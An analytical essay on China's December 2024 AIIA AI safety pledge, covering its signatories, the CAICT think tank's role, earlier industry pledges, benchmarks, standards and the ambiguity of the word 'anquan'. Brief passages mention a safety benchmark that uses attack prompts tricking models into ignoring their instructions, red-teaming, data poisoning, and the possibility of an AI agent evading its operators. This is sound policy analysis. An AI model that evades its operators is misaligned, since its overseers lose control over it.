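# Joint safety pledges as a way for Chinese AI companies to speak about risk

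## The pledges, the companies and the official bodies behind them

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the "AIIA pledge") on 24 December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body with close ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), issued the document. Its six voluntary commitments cover safety teams, model testing, data, infrastructure, transparency and research. Concordia AI (2025), a Beijing organisation that follows AI safety in China, judged in *AI Safety in China #19* that the pledge was the strongest collective position Chinese industry had yet taken on the subject, although it has no binding enforcement.

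Only companies signed the document, which names no individuals. American AI executives often warn about the technology in essays and posts under their own names, while their Chinese counterparts seldom do. It is unclear whether a company can speak about AI risk through a joint document when its leaders rarely do so individually.

A public statement can have serious consequences for a Chinese executive. The standard example is Jack Ma, co-founder of the financial technology company Ant Group, who told a Shanghai summit on 24 October 2020 that regulation was stifling innovation and that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality. *How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth* (Zhai, Zhu and Leng, 2020) recounted that Ant was then days away from a record $37 billion stock market listing, which regulators stopped. Fortune (2020) reported the conventional wisdom at the time that the speech had doomed the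 listing, and cited a Reuters report that senior regulators were "furious". But Ma was attacking regulators, so his case is weak evidence of what would happen to an executive who talked about AI risk.

AI safety is an officially approved subject in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, records that the Communist Party's Central Committee called in July 2024 for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Some executives have talked about safety too, though seldom. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the chief executive of the start-up Baichuan compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and the head of Moonshot AI raised the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". The heads of Zhipu AI and ModelBest spoke about safety at the same event in milder terms. Zhipu's chief executive,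 Zhang Peng, later signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts no signatories from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

By September 2026, Chinese executives had a further reason for caution. After the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI had all endorsed some kind of slowdown, the state-run newspaper Global Times published an investigation, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), that attributed the calls to a wish to keep market dominance. A Chinese executive who then repeated the American warnings would have been siding with people whom a state paper had just accused of bad faith. Eric Xu of Huawei, a signatory of the AIIA pledge, publicly argued that month that Chinese labs could not yet perceive the risks that American labs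 reported and should build faster, according to Stan (2026) in *'Speed up their pace'*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has kept a low profile throughout, and Feng (2026) had to work from a leaked transcript in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*.

*Personal exposure* is the political, legal or commercial risk that an executive takes by making a statement in their own name. A *sanctioned channel* is a way of speaking in public that an official or state-linked body has organised or approved. The AIIA pledge is a sanctioned channel. Whether it also reduces anyone's personal exposure is a hypothesis, and there is no public record of a signatory giving this as its reason for signing. Companies could have signed for more ordinary reasons, such as to keep good standing with a ministry, to have a document to show foreign customers, or because they were concerned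 about the risks. If the pledge contains little about severe risk, it also offers an executive little protection.

### The ministry, the think tank and the alliance

MIIT is the central government ministry in charge of industrial policy, telecommunications and software. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, publishes perhaps more on AI governance than any comparable Chinese institution, in Concordia AI's estimate. CAICT announced the December 2024 pledge, which AIIA issued.

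*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes AIIA as an industry consortium that MIIT guides, while some other accounts treat it as part of CAICT. The alliance's history and largely corporate membership support Singer's description. CAICT, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and other institutions set it up in October 2017 to help carry out that year's national AI plan, under the lead of four central government bodies: MIIT, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the Cyberspace Administration of China. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a study by two Georgetown University researchers (Luong and Arnold, 2021), found 567 named members on the alliance's membership list, of which 511 were companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government entities.

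CAICT does, however, run the alliance's secretariat. It described itself as AIIA's "secretariat unit" in a July 2025 notice accompanying a later pledge, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The same notice lists Yu Xiaohui as both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA. Hu Naying, who works on safety and governance at CAICT, also heads the governance group of AIIA's safety committee, according to a staff profile on the AI Standards Hub, a British website. AIIA is therefore more accurately described as a membership consortium, under MIIT's guidance, whose office CAICT staffs, than as "part of CAICT".

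The companies' majority also gives them less influence than it suggests. AIIA has described itself as "driven by the market and dominated by companies", but Luong and Arnold found that the state's share was largest in the top of its three membership tiers. State-owned enterprises and government members made up nearly half of the 28 vice-chairs, 19 percent of the board members below them and 9 percent of the ordinary members. Luong and Arnold concluded that the alliance's activities probably follow the central government's priorities when they differ from the industry's. Their membership data date from March 2020, so the exact shares will have changed.

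MIIT officials have also taken part in the alliance's more recent meetings. Wang Jiangping, a former MIIT vice minister who chairs the alliance's strategic committee, attended its plenary in Beijing in February 2026, as did Yu and a serving MIIT official, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. At the next plenary, in Wuhan that April, another ministry official gave the keynote and set out MIIT's five priorities for the AI industry to more than 300 participants, SESEC reports in *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026).

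Membership can also bring money. AIIA has held national competitions whose finalists typically received investment, tax benefits or research subsidies. iDeepWise, which won the 2018 medical AI contest, received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund. Sums like these can determine whether a young company survives, though they matter very little to Alibaba. They give start-ups one reason to stay on good terms with the alliance, separate from anyone's personal exposure.

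The pledge does not name MIIT, but Singer argues that the ministry's implicit backing gives the promises particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually stay close to government priorities. Signing carries little political risk for a company, since officials have in effect approved the wording beforehand, but refusing could look like criticism of the ministry.

### The research network

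A group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks announced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. Its founding members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Two more members, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, are under MIIT.

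CnAISDA is a coalition with little organizational structure of its own. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (2025) that its main function was to represent China in international discussions of AI. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to be set up to test advanced models itself, though several of its members run evaluations. Its leaders have said that the government supports it, and Singer and colleagues consider this credible, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

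CAICT belongs to CnAISDA and also runs AIIA's office. The 2025 Framework came out of that connection. It is a seven-point expansion of AIIA's December 2024 pledge, and its preamble presents CnAISDA's members, led by CAICT, as the bodies launching the commitments. Yu Xiaohui released it together with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Lab and the other MIIT think tank. CAICT then undertook, in both its roles, to work with the signatory companies on putting the Framework into practice. CnAISDA, which has a foreign audience, thus became the pledge's second sponsor, while CAICT remained in charge of it.

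### The first signatories

Readers of the English translation can easily miss some of the best-known names. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) ends with a list of registered companies, in which DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu Technology". The start-up 01.AI is "Beijing Zero One Everything Technology". ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed through its cloud subsidiary, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. Under their familiar names, the seventeen fall into four groups:

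| Group | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Start-ups building large language models | DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| Large technology firms | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through Volcano Engine), Huawei, Tencent, 360 |
| Older AI firms | iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime, 4Paradigm |
| State telecom companies | China Mobile, China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary) |

The older AI firms became known before the current generation of chatbots, iFlytek for voice recognition and Megvii and SenseTime for facial recognition. China Mobile had been a vice-chair of AIIA. Ant Group, whose listing collapsed after Ma's speech, is also on the list.

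The seventeen companies are a small fraction of AIIA's membership, but they include most of the leading Chinese developers. Two notable start-ups, Moonshot AI and StepFun, are missing from this first list. Moonshot's absence is more striking because in January 2025 Singer already counted its reasoning model, along with DeepSeek's, among the competitors of OpenAI's o1.

Three of the four chief executives who spoke about safety at the June 2024 conference led companies that were not among the pledge's first signatories (Baichuan, Moonshot and ModelBest). DeepSeek, whose founder hardly ever speaks in public, signed. This pattern would fit a joint pledge taking the place of personal statements. But Zhipu did both, four speeches at one conference are a small sample, and all of them came six months before there was a pledge to sign. The three absent companies may also have had reasons unrelated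 to what their executives were willing to say.

### From Seoul to the 2025 Framework

The AIIA pledge followed an international one, and the order of events matters for how the Chinese documents came to look as they do.

- **21–22 May 2024.** The British and South Korean governments announce the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies sign, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports, and Zhipu is the only Chinese one.
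- **24 December 2024.** Seventeen Chinese companies, Zhipu again among them, endorse the AIIA pledge.
- **February 2025.** MiniMax and 01.AI add their names to the Seoul commitments, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. A few days later, CnAISDA makes its first appearance in Paris.
- **26 July 2025.** CAICT and its partners release the 2025 Framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

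Singer sees this sequence as typical of China, which often starts a domestic project before it moves closer to an international one, because an idea with Chinese roots has more lasting legitimacy at home. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. On this reading, the AIIA pledge gave companies a Chinese text to sign on a subject that had first reached them through foreign governments. MiniMax and 01.AI fit this pattern, since both signed at home first and abroad about six weeks later.

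Joint pledges have since become routine, and recent ones cover AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without constant direction. In July 2026 a different body, the China Internet Association, released a pact involving Baidu and other companies on how agents handle personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). On 4 November 2026 CAICT led twenty founding organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, in launching a "Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development" at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the convention's eight measures, which include strengthening security, improving internal oversight and getting agents into factories and businesses faster.

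## How the industry alliance drafts a pledge and turns it into standards

The think tank CAICT researched, drafted and released the AIIA pledge through the alliance, according to its report on how industry should govern AI safety, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). Drafting is one step in a longer process that appears to begin with an official priority and may end in technical standards or law. Public documents cover the middle of that process much better than its beginning or end.

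| Step | What happened | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Officials set a priority | A Communist Party resolution of July 2024 linked AI safety with national security | Documented: the resolution. Inferred: that it prompted the pledge |
| CAICT drafts | CAICT researched and wrote the text | Documented, except for what companies contributed |
| AIIA publishes, companies sign | 17 companies signed in December 2024, and the total had reached 22 by January 2026 | Documented |
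| CAICT collects evidence | CAICT asked signatories for details by 15 March 2025, and 18 companies published some that July | Documented |
| Evidence feeds benchmarks and standards | CAICT runs a safety benchmark and leads work on a risk-management standard | Documented: both projects. Inferred: that the companies' evidence shaped them |
| Standards become binding rules | No known case from this pledge | Inferred from AIIA's work in 2019 and 2020 |

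Only timing links the pledge to the Party's priority. Concordia AI traces the July 2024 resolution through to a revised national emergency plan and a Politburo study session, both in February 2025, but no public document shows MIIT or the Party instructing CAICT to write a pledge. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, records that AIIA had already founded a Safety and Security Governance Committee in September 2023, ten months before the resolution, and tasked it with supporting policy development. The Seoul commitments are a closer model for the pledge's text, since Singer found some of the language identical. The resolution may have made it safe for CAICT to take up the subject without being why CAICT did so.

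CAICT followed up by asking the signatories how they had organised their safety teams and what datasets they used for safety evaluations, so that it could compile best practices for the industry. It also pointed them to two American documents, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and encouraged them to share their own methods of evaluating risk.

### The pledges of 2019 and 2020

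According to Singer, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and wrote an industry self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020. Singer argues that the recommendations became the foundation for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that is right, the December 2024 pledge could be an early sketch of binding rules on advanced AI.

AIIA produced two pledges in this period, and only one of them dealt with recommendation algorithms. The better-known one is the general "Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline". AIIA released it as a draft on 31 May 2019 and took comments until 30 June. New America's *Translation* (2019) has eighteen articles. Signatories would have promised to keep AI systems under human supervision, so that people could promptly take over if they were losing control, and to make the systems' decisions explainable.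 They would also have promised to carry out ethics reviews, help write standards and retrain workers whose jobs AI had replaced. No final version seems to be public. The draft does not mention recommendation algorithms or deepfakes, so it can hardly have been the basis for rules about them.

The other pledge came from work commissioned by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Sheehan reconstructs the episode from a slide deck on AIIA's website. In early 2019 CAC had the alliance create a "Cyberspace Technical Committee" to study AI's role in online content, and CAICT led it with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee drafted a self-discipline pledge for recommendation algorithms, in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online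 culture". It also wrote technical requirements for algorithms that recommend news and financial information. By 2020 AIIA had turned these into a certificate for "trustworthy" news recommendation systems.

The committee mostly gathered information on deepfakes. In January 2020 it began asking companies to describe their software for making or detecting them and share any recommendations. It also started developing a way to evaluate detection tools and built a prototype system for managing fabricated video. Sheehan's account doesn't mention a deepfake pledge.

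The committee's pledge on recommendation algorithms does resemble the final rules, which four agencies signed on 31 December 2021. Article 17 of the rules requires providers to let users switch recommendations off and delete the tags that describe them (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2022). Article 6 requires providers to "vigorously disseminate positive energy". The pledge contains both ideas. The rules added penalties, including fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for a provider that refuses to correct a breach of Article 17.

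But CAC had already made versions of both ideas binding in December 2019, during the committee's first year. Its rules on online content required platforms to use their algorithms to "actively present" positive information and to respect users' right to make selections, but did not define that right. The pledge and the later law probably resemble each other because CAC was behind both.

The dates fit Singer's argument less well for deepfakes. In November 2019 CAC and two other bodies banned using deep learning to spread fake news and required conspicuous labels on false audio and video. Sheehan thinks this was probably a hurried response to Zao, a face-swapping app that had become the most downloaded in Apple's Chinese store that August. The committee started collecting examples of deepfake software two months after those rules came out, so the law already required labelling, which became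 a central requirement of the 2022 regulation on "deep synthesis" (the official term for AI-generated media).

Much of what was new in the later rules also came from outside AIIA:

- **The algorithm registry**, to which companies must report certain algorithms. A legal scholar had called for one in 2016, and an expert whom CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.
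- **Protections for delivery workers.** Advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that these came from a magazine exposé of September 2020 and the public anger that followed.
- **The ban on using algorithms for monopolistic conduct.** China's market regulator most likely asked for it when it joined as a co-signatory.
- **The term "deep synthesis".** Tencent's research institute promoted it in May 2020 as a neutral replacement for "deepfake".

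The political impulse also predated the committee. In 2017, state media attacked the recommendation algorithm of ByteDance's news app Toutiao after ByteDance's founder denied that the app needed an editor-in-chief. In April 2018, CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

Sheehan makes a more modest claim than Singer. He argues that the committee gave CAC a chance to learn about the technologies and try out possible rules, and that the committee's pledge, standards and certificates were "a rough sketch" of the regulation to come. The evidence supports Sheehan's claim. A company that followed AIIA's work in 2020 would have had a fair idea of what CAC would propose on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, but would not have foreseen the registry.

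The precedent is also an imperfect guide to the December 2024 pledge because a different regulator was involved. CAC commissioned the 2019 committee and then wrote the law. In its account of the newer pledge, CAICT mentions no commission from CAC or anyone else. The two efforts do share a leader in Shi Lin, a CAICT director who led the 2019 committee and then became head of AIIA's safety committee.

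Article 5 of the final recommendation rules encourages industry bodies to strengthen self-discipline, set standards and guide companies in following the law. The deep synthesis rules contain a nearly identical article, according to the law firm Sidley's translation (2022). Chinese regulators thus still encourage self-discipline alongside binding rules, so a new pledge does not necessarily mean that a new law is coming.

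### Domestic versions of foreign initiatives

The main evidence for Singer's other claim, that China tends to launch a domestic project before it joins a foreign one, is that the Global AI Governance Initiative came two weeks before the Bletchley Declaration. The domestic versions use what Singer calls "Party-speak". According to CAICT, the initiative called for, among other things, a system of testing and assessing AI by level of risk. China describes the two documents as complementary and often praises Bletchley, but its officials have continued to cite their own text. Concordia AI reports that Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing referred to it at the Paris summit in February 2025, more than a year after China signed the Bletchley Declaration. That fits the idea that a domestic document gives officials a text of their own to rely on.

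The evidence for a deliberate sequence is thin, though. Two weeks is very little time for a domestic text to prepare anyone for a foreign one, and China could equally have issued the initiative to compete with the British summit. Signing at Bletchley also committed China to little. The declaration was non-binding, and all 28 governments present signed it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

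The Seoul commitments came seven months before the AIIA pledge. Their drafters had approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there. Singer hoped that the AIIA pledge would lead more of them to join. By September 2025 the Seoul commitments had 20 signatories by CAICT's count, four more than at the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI are two of the four, so at most two other AIIA signatories can have joined. For most of the companies that signed it, the AIIA pledge has so far been a substitute for the Seoul commitments.

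### What the state and the companies gain

Regulators get information from companies that understand the technology better than they do. When CAC officials met ByteDance about the algorithm registry, they showed so little understanding of the technical details that the company's representatives resorted to metaphors, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Sheehan cites. Through AIIA, officials can learn what companies already do without writing a law requiring companies to report it. CAICT's 2026 report describes practices at Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and China Mobile, all signatories, as examples for the rest of the industry. It does not say whether these examples came from the pledge or from CAICT's other dealings with the companies.

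The pledge is also useful abroad. According to the announcement of the 2025 Framework, carried by the Chinese site Secrss, foreign participants at the World AI Conference highly praised China for getting leading companies to make voluntary safety commitments. This is the organisers' own account, but it shows that they wanted a foreign audience to see the pledge and thought the audience's reaction worth reporting at home.

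By signing the pledge, a company gets goodwill, which is hard to measure, and some early knowledge of the rules. AIIA and CAICT already evaluate and certify a wide range of AI products, including facial-recognition turnstiles. Sheehan found that these certificates don't give a company full legal protection, but they indicate where regulation is heading and help sell products to government buyers. The pledge doesn't come with a certificate, but it keeps a company in contact with the people who issue them.

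Companies may also influence how officials describe a problem. CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile and others for guidance and support with its 2026 report. But this influence can backfire. Tencent promoted the term "deep synthesis" to make AI-generated media sound less sinister, and CAC adopted the term along with Tencent's broad definition, so the regulation covered AI-written text and image enhancement as well as face-swapping. A company that tells CAICT about its safety tests runs a similar risk, because CAICT could make those tests the minimum for everyone.

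Goodwill at MIIT may not help a chatbot developer much with the approval that matters most, registration with CAC. CAC runs the registry, although MIIT co-signed the rules behind it. The registry began as a simple filing system, but from 2023 regulators used it more like a licence, withholding acceptance until satisfied that a model was safe enough.

### Whether the signature is voluntary, and whose words it endorses

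Governments elsewhere also convene voluntary pledges, so a regulator's involvement does not by itself make the AIIA pledge unusual or involuntary. The British and South Korean governments "secured" the Seoul commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The closest parallel to the AIIA pledge is the European Union's AI Pact, whose signatories promised to start applying the principles of the EU's AI Act before it took effect. The first group of signatories included more than a hundred companies, according to the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024).

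The European companies, however, could read the law they were promising to start following early. China had no general AI law when the AIIA signatories committed themselves, and in March 2025 its legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on one. The signatories therefore endorsed a text without knowing what officials would later base on it.

The consequences of refusing to sign are unknown. Some evidence suggests that companies could decline. Moonshot and StepFun stayed off the first list without any known penalty, and only five more companies signed over the following year, so this does not look like a campaign to enrol the whole industry. But CAICT has not said whom it invited, and a company that turned it down would have little reason to say so publicly. The pressure to sign presumably also varies between companies. China Mobile is owned by the state, so its signature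 is almost no evidence of what a private company would freely choose.

The drafting record suggests that the wording came from CAICT. Article 18 of AIIA's 2019 draft gave the alliance sole charge of writing, revising and interpreting the text, and Article 15 committed signatories to following "relevant state provisions". Members and the public had a month to comment on that draft. CAICT mentions no comment period for the December 2024 pledge, though it may well have consulted companies privately.

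The AIIA pledge is therefore best read as a state think tank's statement that companies agreed to endorse. A company's signature is weak evidence of what its managers believe about AI risk. An executive could use the pledge to avoid answering for the wording, but not to raise a danger that CAICT had left out. Each company's later disclosures about its own practices are closer to a statement of its own views.

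### From pledge to benchmark and standard

In its 2026 report, CAICT proposes that the industry use self-discipline pledges, together with controlled test environments and outside partners, to check whether companies' disclosures are true and their measures work. It expects safety benchmarks to develop from the bottom up in this way. As its foreign model, it cites a Singaporean pilot in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested within a common framework and the organisers published a report on the results. CAICT reports no such checks on the AIIA signatories so far.

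The alliance already has a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. CAICT and more than 30 other organisations launched this AI Safety Benchmark through AIIA. Its more than one million test items cover legal and political red lines, data security and social ethics. It uses over 20 attack methods, such as prompts that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. A separate part for models that write code has over 15,000 items in nine programming languages. In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark under five headings: content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks.

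CAICT acknowledges that Chinese developers have no agreed safety test methods, datasets or measures, so results from different institutions are hard to compare. It also finds that companies struggle to turn abstract principles into practical requirements. This criticism applies to CAICT's own pledge as well.

CAICT is leading the development of a standard on what companies need to manage AI risk, which would be more specific than the pledge. Its requirements for organisation, procedures and risk control overlap with the pledge's promises on safety teams and risk management. The signatories' answers would therefore be an obvious source for the standard, though CAICT has not said that it is using them.

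MIIT has a wider plan for standards, which did not depend on the pledge. The ministry set up a technical committee for AI standards in December 2024, the same month that companies signed the pledge. On 27 March 2025 the committee released a draft guide to future standards on AI safety governance, including risk classification and the safety of AI agents. It aimed to complete the standards within two to three years. The draft appeared twelve days after CAICT's deadline for the signatories' details, too soon to have drawn much on them. The committee published the 2025 edition of the guide that July. Individual standards under it could still use what companies have disclosed.

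Technical standards can have considerable force in China even when no law mentions them. In October 2023 a Chinese standards body drafted tests for generative AI models to pass before they entered CAC's registry. Each training dataset would have to contain less than 4 percent objectionable material, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts would have to be acceptable. Sheehan describes the draft as a successor to informal talks between companies and regulators about what was safe enough. A risk-management standard could become compulsory in the same way if an agency made it a condition for approval, though no agency is known to have proposed that.

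In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, a different institute under MIIT, started work on its own benchmark and invited companies and experts to help build it (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The centre said that existing frameworks, which seem to include AIIA's, could not meet the needs of safety governance. Its tests are to cover 31 risks and combine automated stress testing with human oversight. They will assess content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness.

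Chen's report does not connect this benchmark with the AIIA pledge. Companies can help build the benchmark without signing anything, which gives them another way to influence how the ministry tests their models. The centre's six dimensions have no separate heading for frontier risks, but AIIA's benchmark has had one since 2025.

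## What the Chinese pledge says about risk and what it leaves out

The strongest risk language in the AIIA pledge is in two short phrases. In the preamble, the signatories acknowledge "unpredictable risks", and in the sixth commitment they promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The pledge doesn't explain either phrase. Most of the rest covers work that a company's security and quality-control teams would do anyway, such as encrypting data, testing products and writing documentation.

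### The preamble

The preamble treats safety as a support for development. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), the English text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, opens with the "technological dividends" of AI and only then turns to risk. The signatories say they made the pledge to "seize this new round of development opportunities". They promise to use high-level safety measures to support "high-quality development", a standard phrase in Chinese economic policy.

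Senior officials make the same argument. Concordia AI reported that at Davos in January 2025, four weeks after the pledge, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car on a highway, whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Someone who holds this view can still take the risks seriously, and in the same speech Ding called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a probable but neglected threat. But a promise to halt development fits badly in a document that treats safety work as a way to speed development up.

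The preamble also makes the signatories "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders", but none of the six commitments gives stakeholders a procedure for exercising that oversight. Outsiders can therefore check only what a company chooses to publish and what they can observe by using its products.

### The six commitments

Commitment I requires a company to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and security, set up specialised teams to assess risks, and manage those risks from development through to deployment. The company must also take "appropriate" safety measures when it releases a model as open source. Singer finds the pledge more specific than the Seoul commitments on open-source releases. An outsider could confirm that a safety team exists if the company published its organisational structure.

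Commitment I also requires companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines". These could work like the risk thresholds in the Seoul text, but each company sets its own, doesn't have to publish them, and isn't required to do anything in particular if a model falls short. Commitment I doesn't mention specific risks, so each company also decides what its baselines should measure.

Under Commitment II, experts must test models before each release or update. Their methods include red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. This list suggests more concern about unreliable answers, such as a wrong dosage or an invented court case, than about models helping someone build a weapon. In tests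 by CAICT, language models hallucinated (gave false or unfounded output) more than 10 percent of the time, and models that also handle other media did so more than 30 percent of the time.

Singer describes the red-teaming in both the Chinese and the Seoul commitments as a way to identify "severe threats". That is a generous reading of Commitment II, which contains nothing about severity. The commitment also sets no pass mark and does not require companies to publish results or withhold a model that performs badly. Outside researchers can test a model once it is available, but they can't learn from this whether the company tested it before release.

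Commitment III's data requirements are among the most specific in the pledge. Companies must detect and deal with data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts corrupted material into a model's training data. They must also encrypt their operational data and control access to trade secrets, private information and files that users upload. An auditor inside the company could check all of this, but the pledge doesn't provide for one, so the public would usually learn of a failure only after a leak.

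Commitment IV is similarly specific about infrastructure. Companies must monitor the software and hardware that run their AI systems, carry out regular penetration tests, in which security staff try to break in, and have an emergency plan that sets out who is responsible for what. They must also "identify and report" vulnerabilities, though the text doesn't specify to whom. Because the emergency plan is for infrastructure, a company could fully meet Commitment IV without having a plan for a model that behaves dangerously on secure servers.

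Commitment V requires companies to explain their safety measures, describe each model's capabilities and limits, and tell the public about potential risks in model documentation, service agreements or elsewhere. It is the easiest commitment for outsiders to check, because anyone can look up whether these documents exist. But each company decides which risks to include, and a service agreement with one line about inaccurate answers would arguably be enough.

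In Commitment VI, which covers research, companies promise to assess "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in frontier applications such as agents and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines). "Uncontrollable elements" could equally mean an agent that evades its operators or a robot arm with a faulty sensor. Outsiders could count and read the companies' papers, because the companies also promise to share their findings, though they do not promise to act on them.

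The pledge is most precise about ordinary security problems and vaguest about the gravest dangers. It lists measures for companies to take against data theft, but treats losing control of an AI agent only as a research topic.

### The meaning of *anquan*

Part of this vagueness comes from the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety and security. Xingyu Zhao, a researcher at Wuhan University, explains the difference in *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026). Safety means keeping a system from harming the world around it, and security means keeping outside threats from harming the system. A self-driving car has a safety problem if poor cameras make it misjudge a bend and a security problem if a hacker has altered its software, though both may lead to the same crash.

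Zhao worries that if engineers write only *anquan* for both safety and security in a review document, reviewers may check whether the engineers have considered every hazard but forget to ask about attackers. Zhao therefore proposes a separate word for security, *anbao* (安保), in technical writing, while keeping the names of existing laws and standards.

The AIIA pledge could lead to the opposite mistake. A company might understand *anquan* mainly as protection against attackers, carry out Commitments III and IV with great care, and believe it had largely kept its promises, while doing very little about the harm its models could cause to others.

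In Chinese regulation, *anquan* also covers political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by Alex Colville, describes AI safety standards that CAC released in March 2025. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least once a month and guard against 31 main risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are listed first. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the AIIA pledge had input into the standards. China Media Project infers that "safety and security" in the pledge probably means the same as in the standards, with political security first.

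Some evidence supports this. The standards had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the signatories would have known about them. Their products also follow the same priorities. When Colville asked in English for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and described the government's work to preserve traditional culture. AIIA's benchmark also covers political red lines.

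But the pledge contains nothing about socialist values or forbidden topics. CAC already requires companies to control political content, so they didn't need to promise it. The standards show how companies use *anquan* when they deal with CAC, but this is only indirect evidence of what they meant by it in a document from a different part of the government.

Other official texts use *anquan* for both political content and long-term dangers. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The standard covers both violations of core socialist values and generative AI's "long-term risks", to which providers should pay close attention.

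*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) mapped the connections between words in Chinese policy texts and found *anquan* at the centre, with "content" and "generative synthesis" among the most influential terms. It concluded that *anquan* in practice means maintaining social order, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from a map of word connections. The map shows that officials discuss *anquan* largely in connection with content, but in the TC260 standard the word clearly covers something else as well.

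The same sentence in the pledge can therefore commit companies to very different things. A company could satisfy Commitment I with an *anquan* baseline that sets a maximum number of data leaks, a maximum share of politically unacceptable answers, or a point at which a model becomes too hard to control. The ambiguity makes the pledge easier to sign, but it makes a signature poor evidence that a company is worried about any particular danger.

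Foreign governments could misread the pledge for the same reason. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) points out that Russian, like Chinese, has a single word for safety and security, and warns that negotiators may misunderstand each other about what an agreement on "AI safety" covers.

### Differences between the Chinese and English texts

CAICT published the 2025 Framework in Chinese and English, and Secrss carries the two versions together. The Framework's first five commitments and most of its preamble repeat the AIIA pledge, so differences in wording between the two versions are relevant to both documents.

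| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能安全承诺 (in the title) | AI *anquan* commitments | "Safety Commitments" in 2024, "Security and Safety Commitments" in 2025 |
| 难以预知的各种风险挑战 | Various risks and challenges that are hard to foresee | "unpredictable risks and complex challenges" |
| 社会信任 | The trust of society | "the trust of the international community" |
| 符合实际需求的安全风险基线 | *Anquan* risk baselines that fit actual needs | "realistic security and safety risk baselines" |
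| 不被人工智能模型非法输出 | Not illegally output by AI models | "Prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models" |
| 公开披露 | Publicly disclose | "Provide clear information" |

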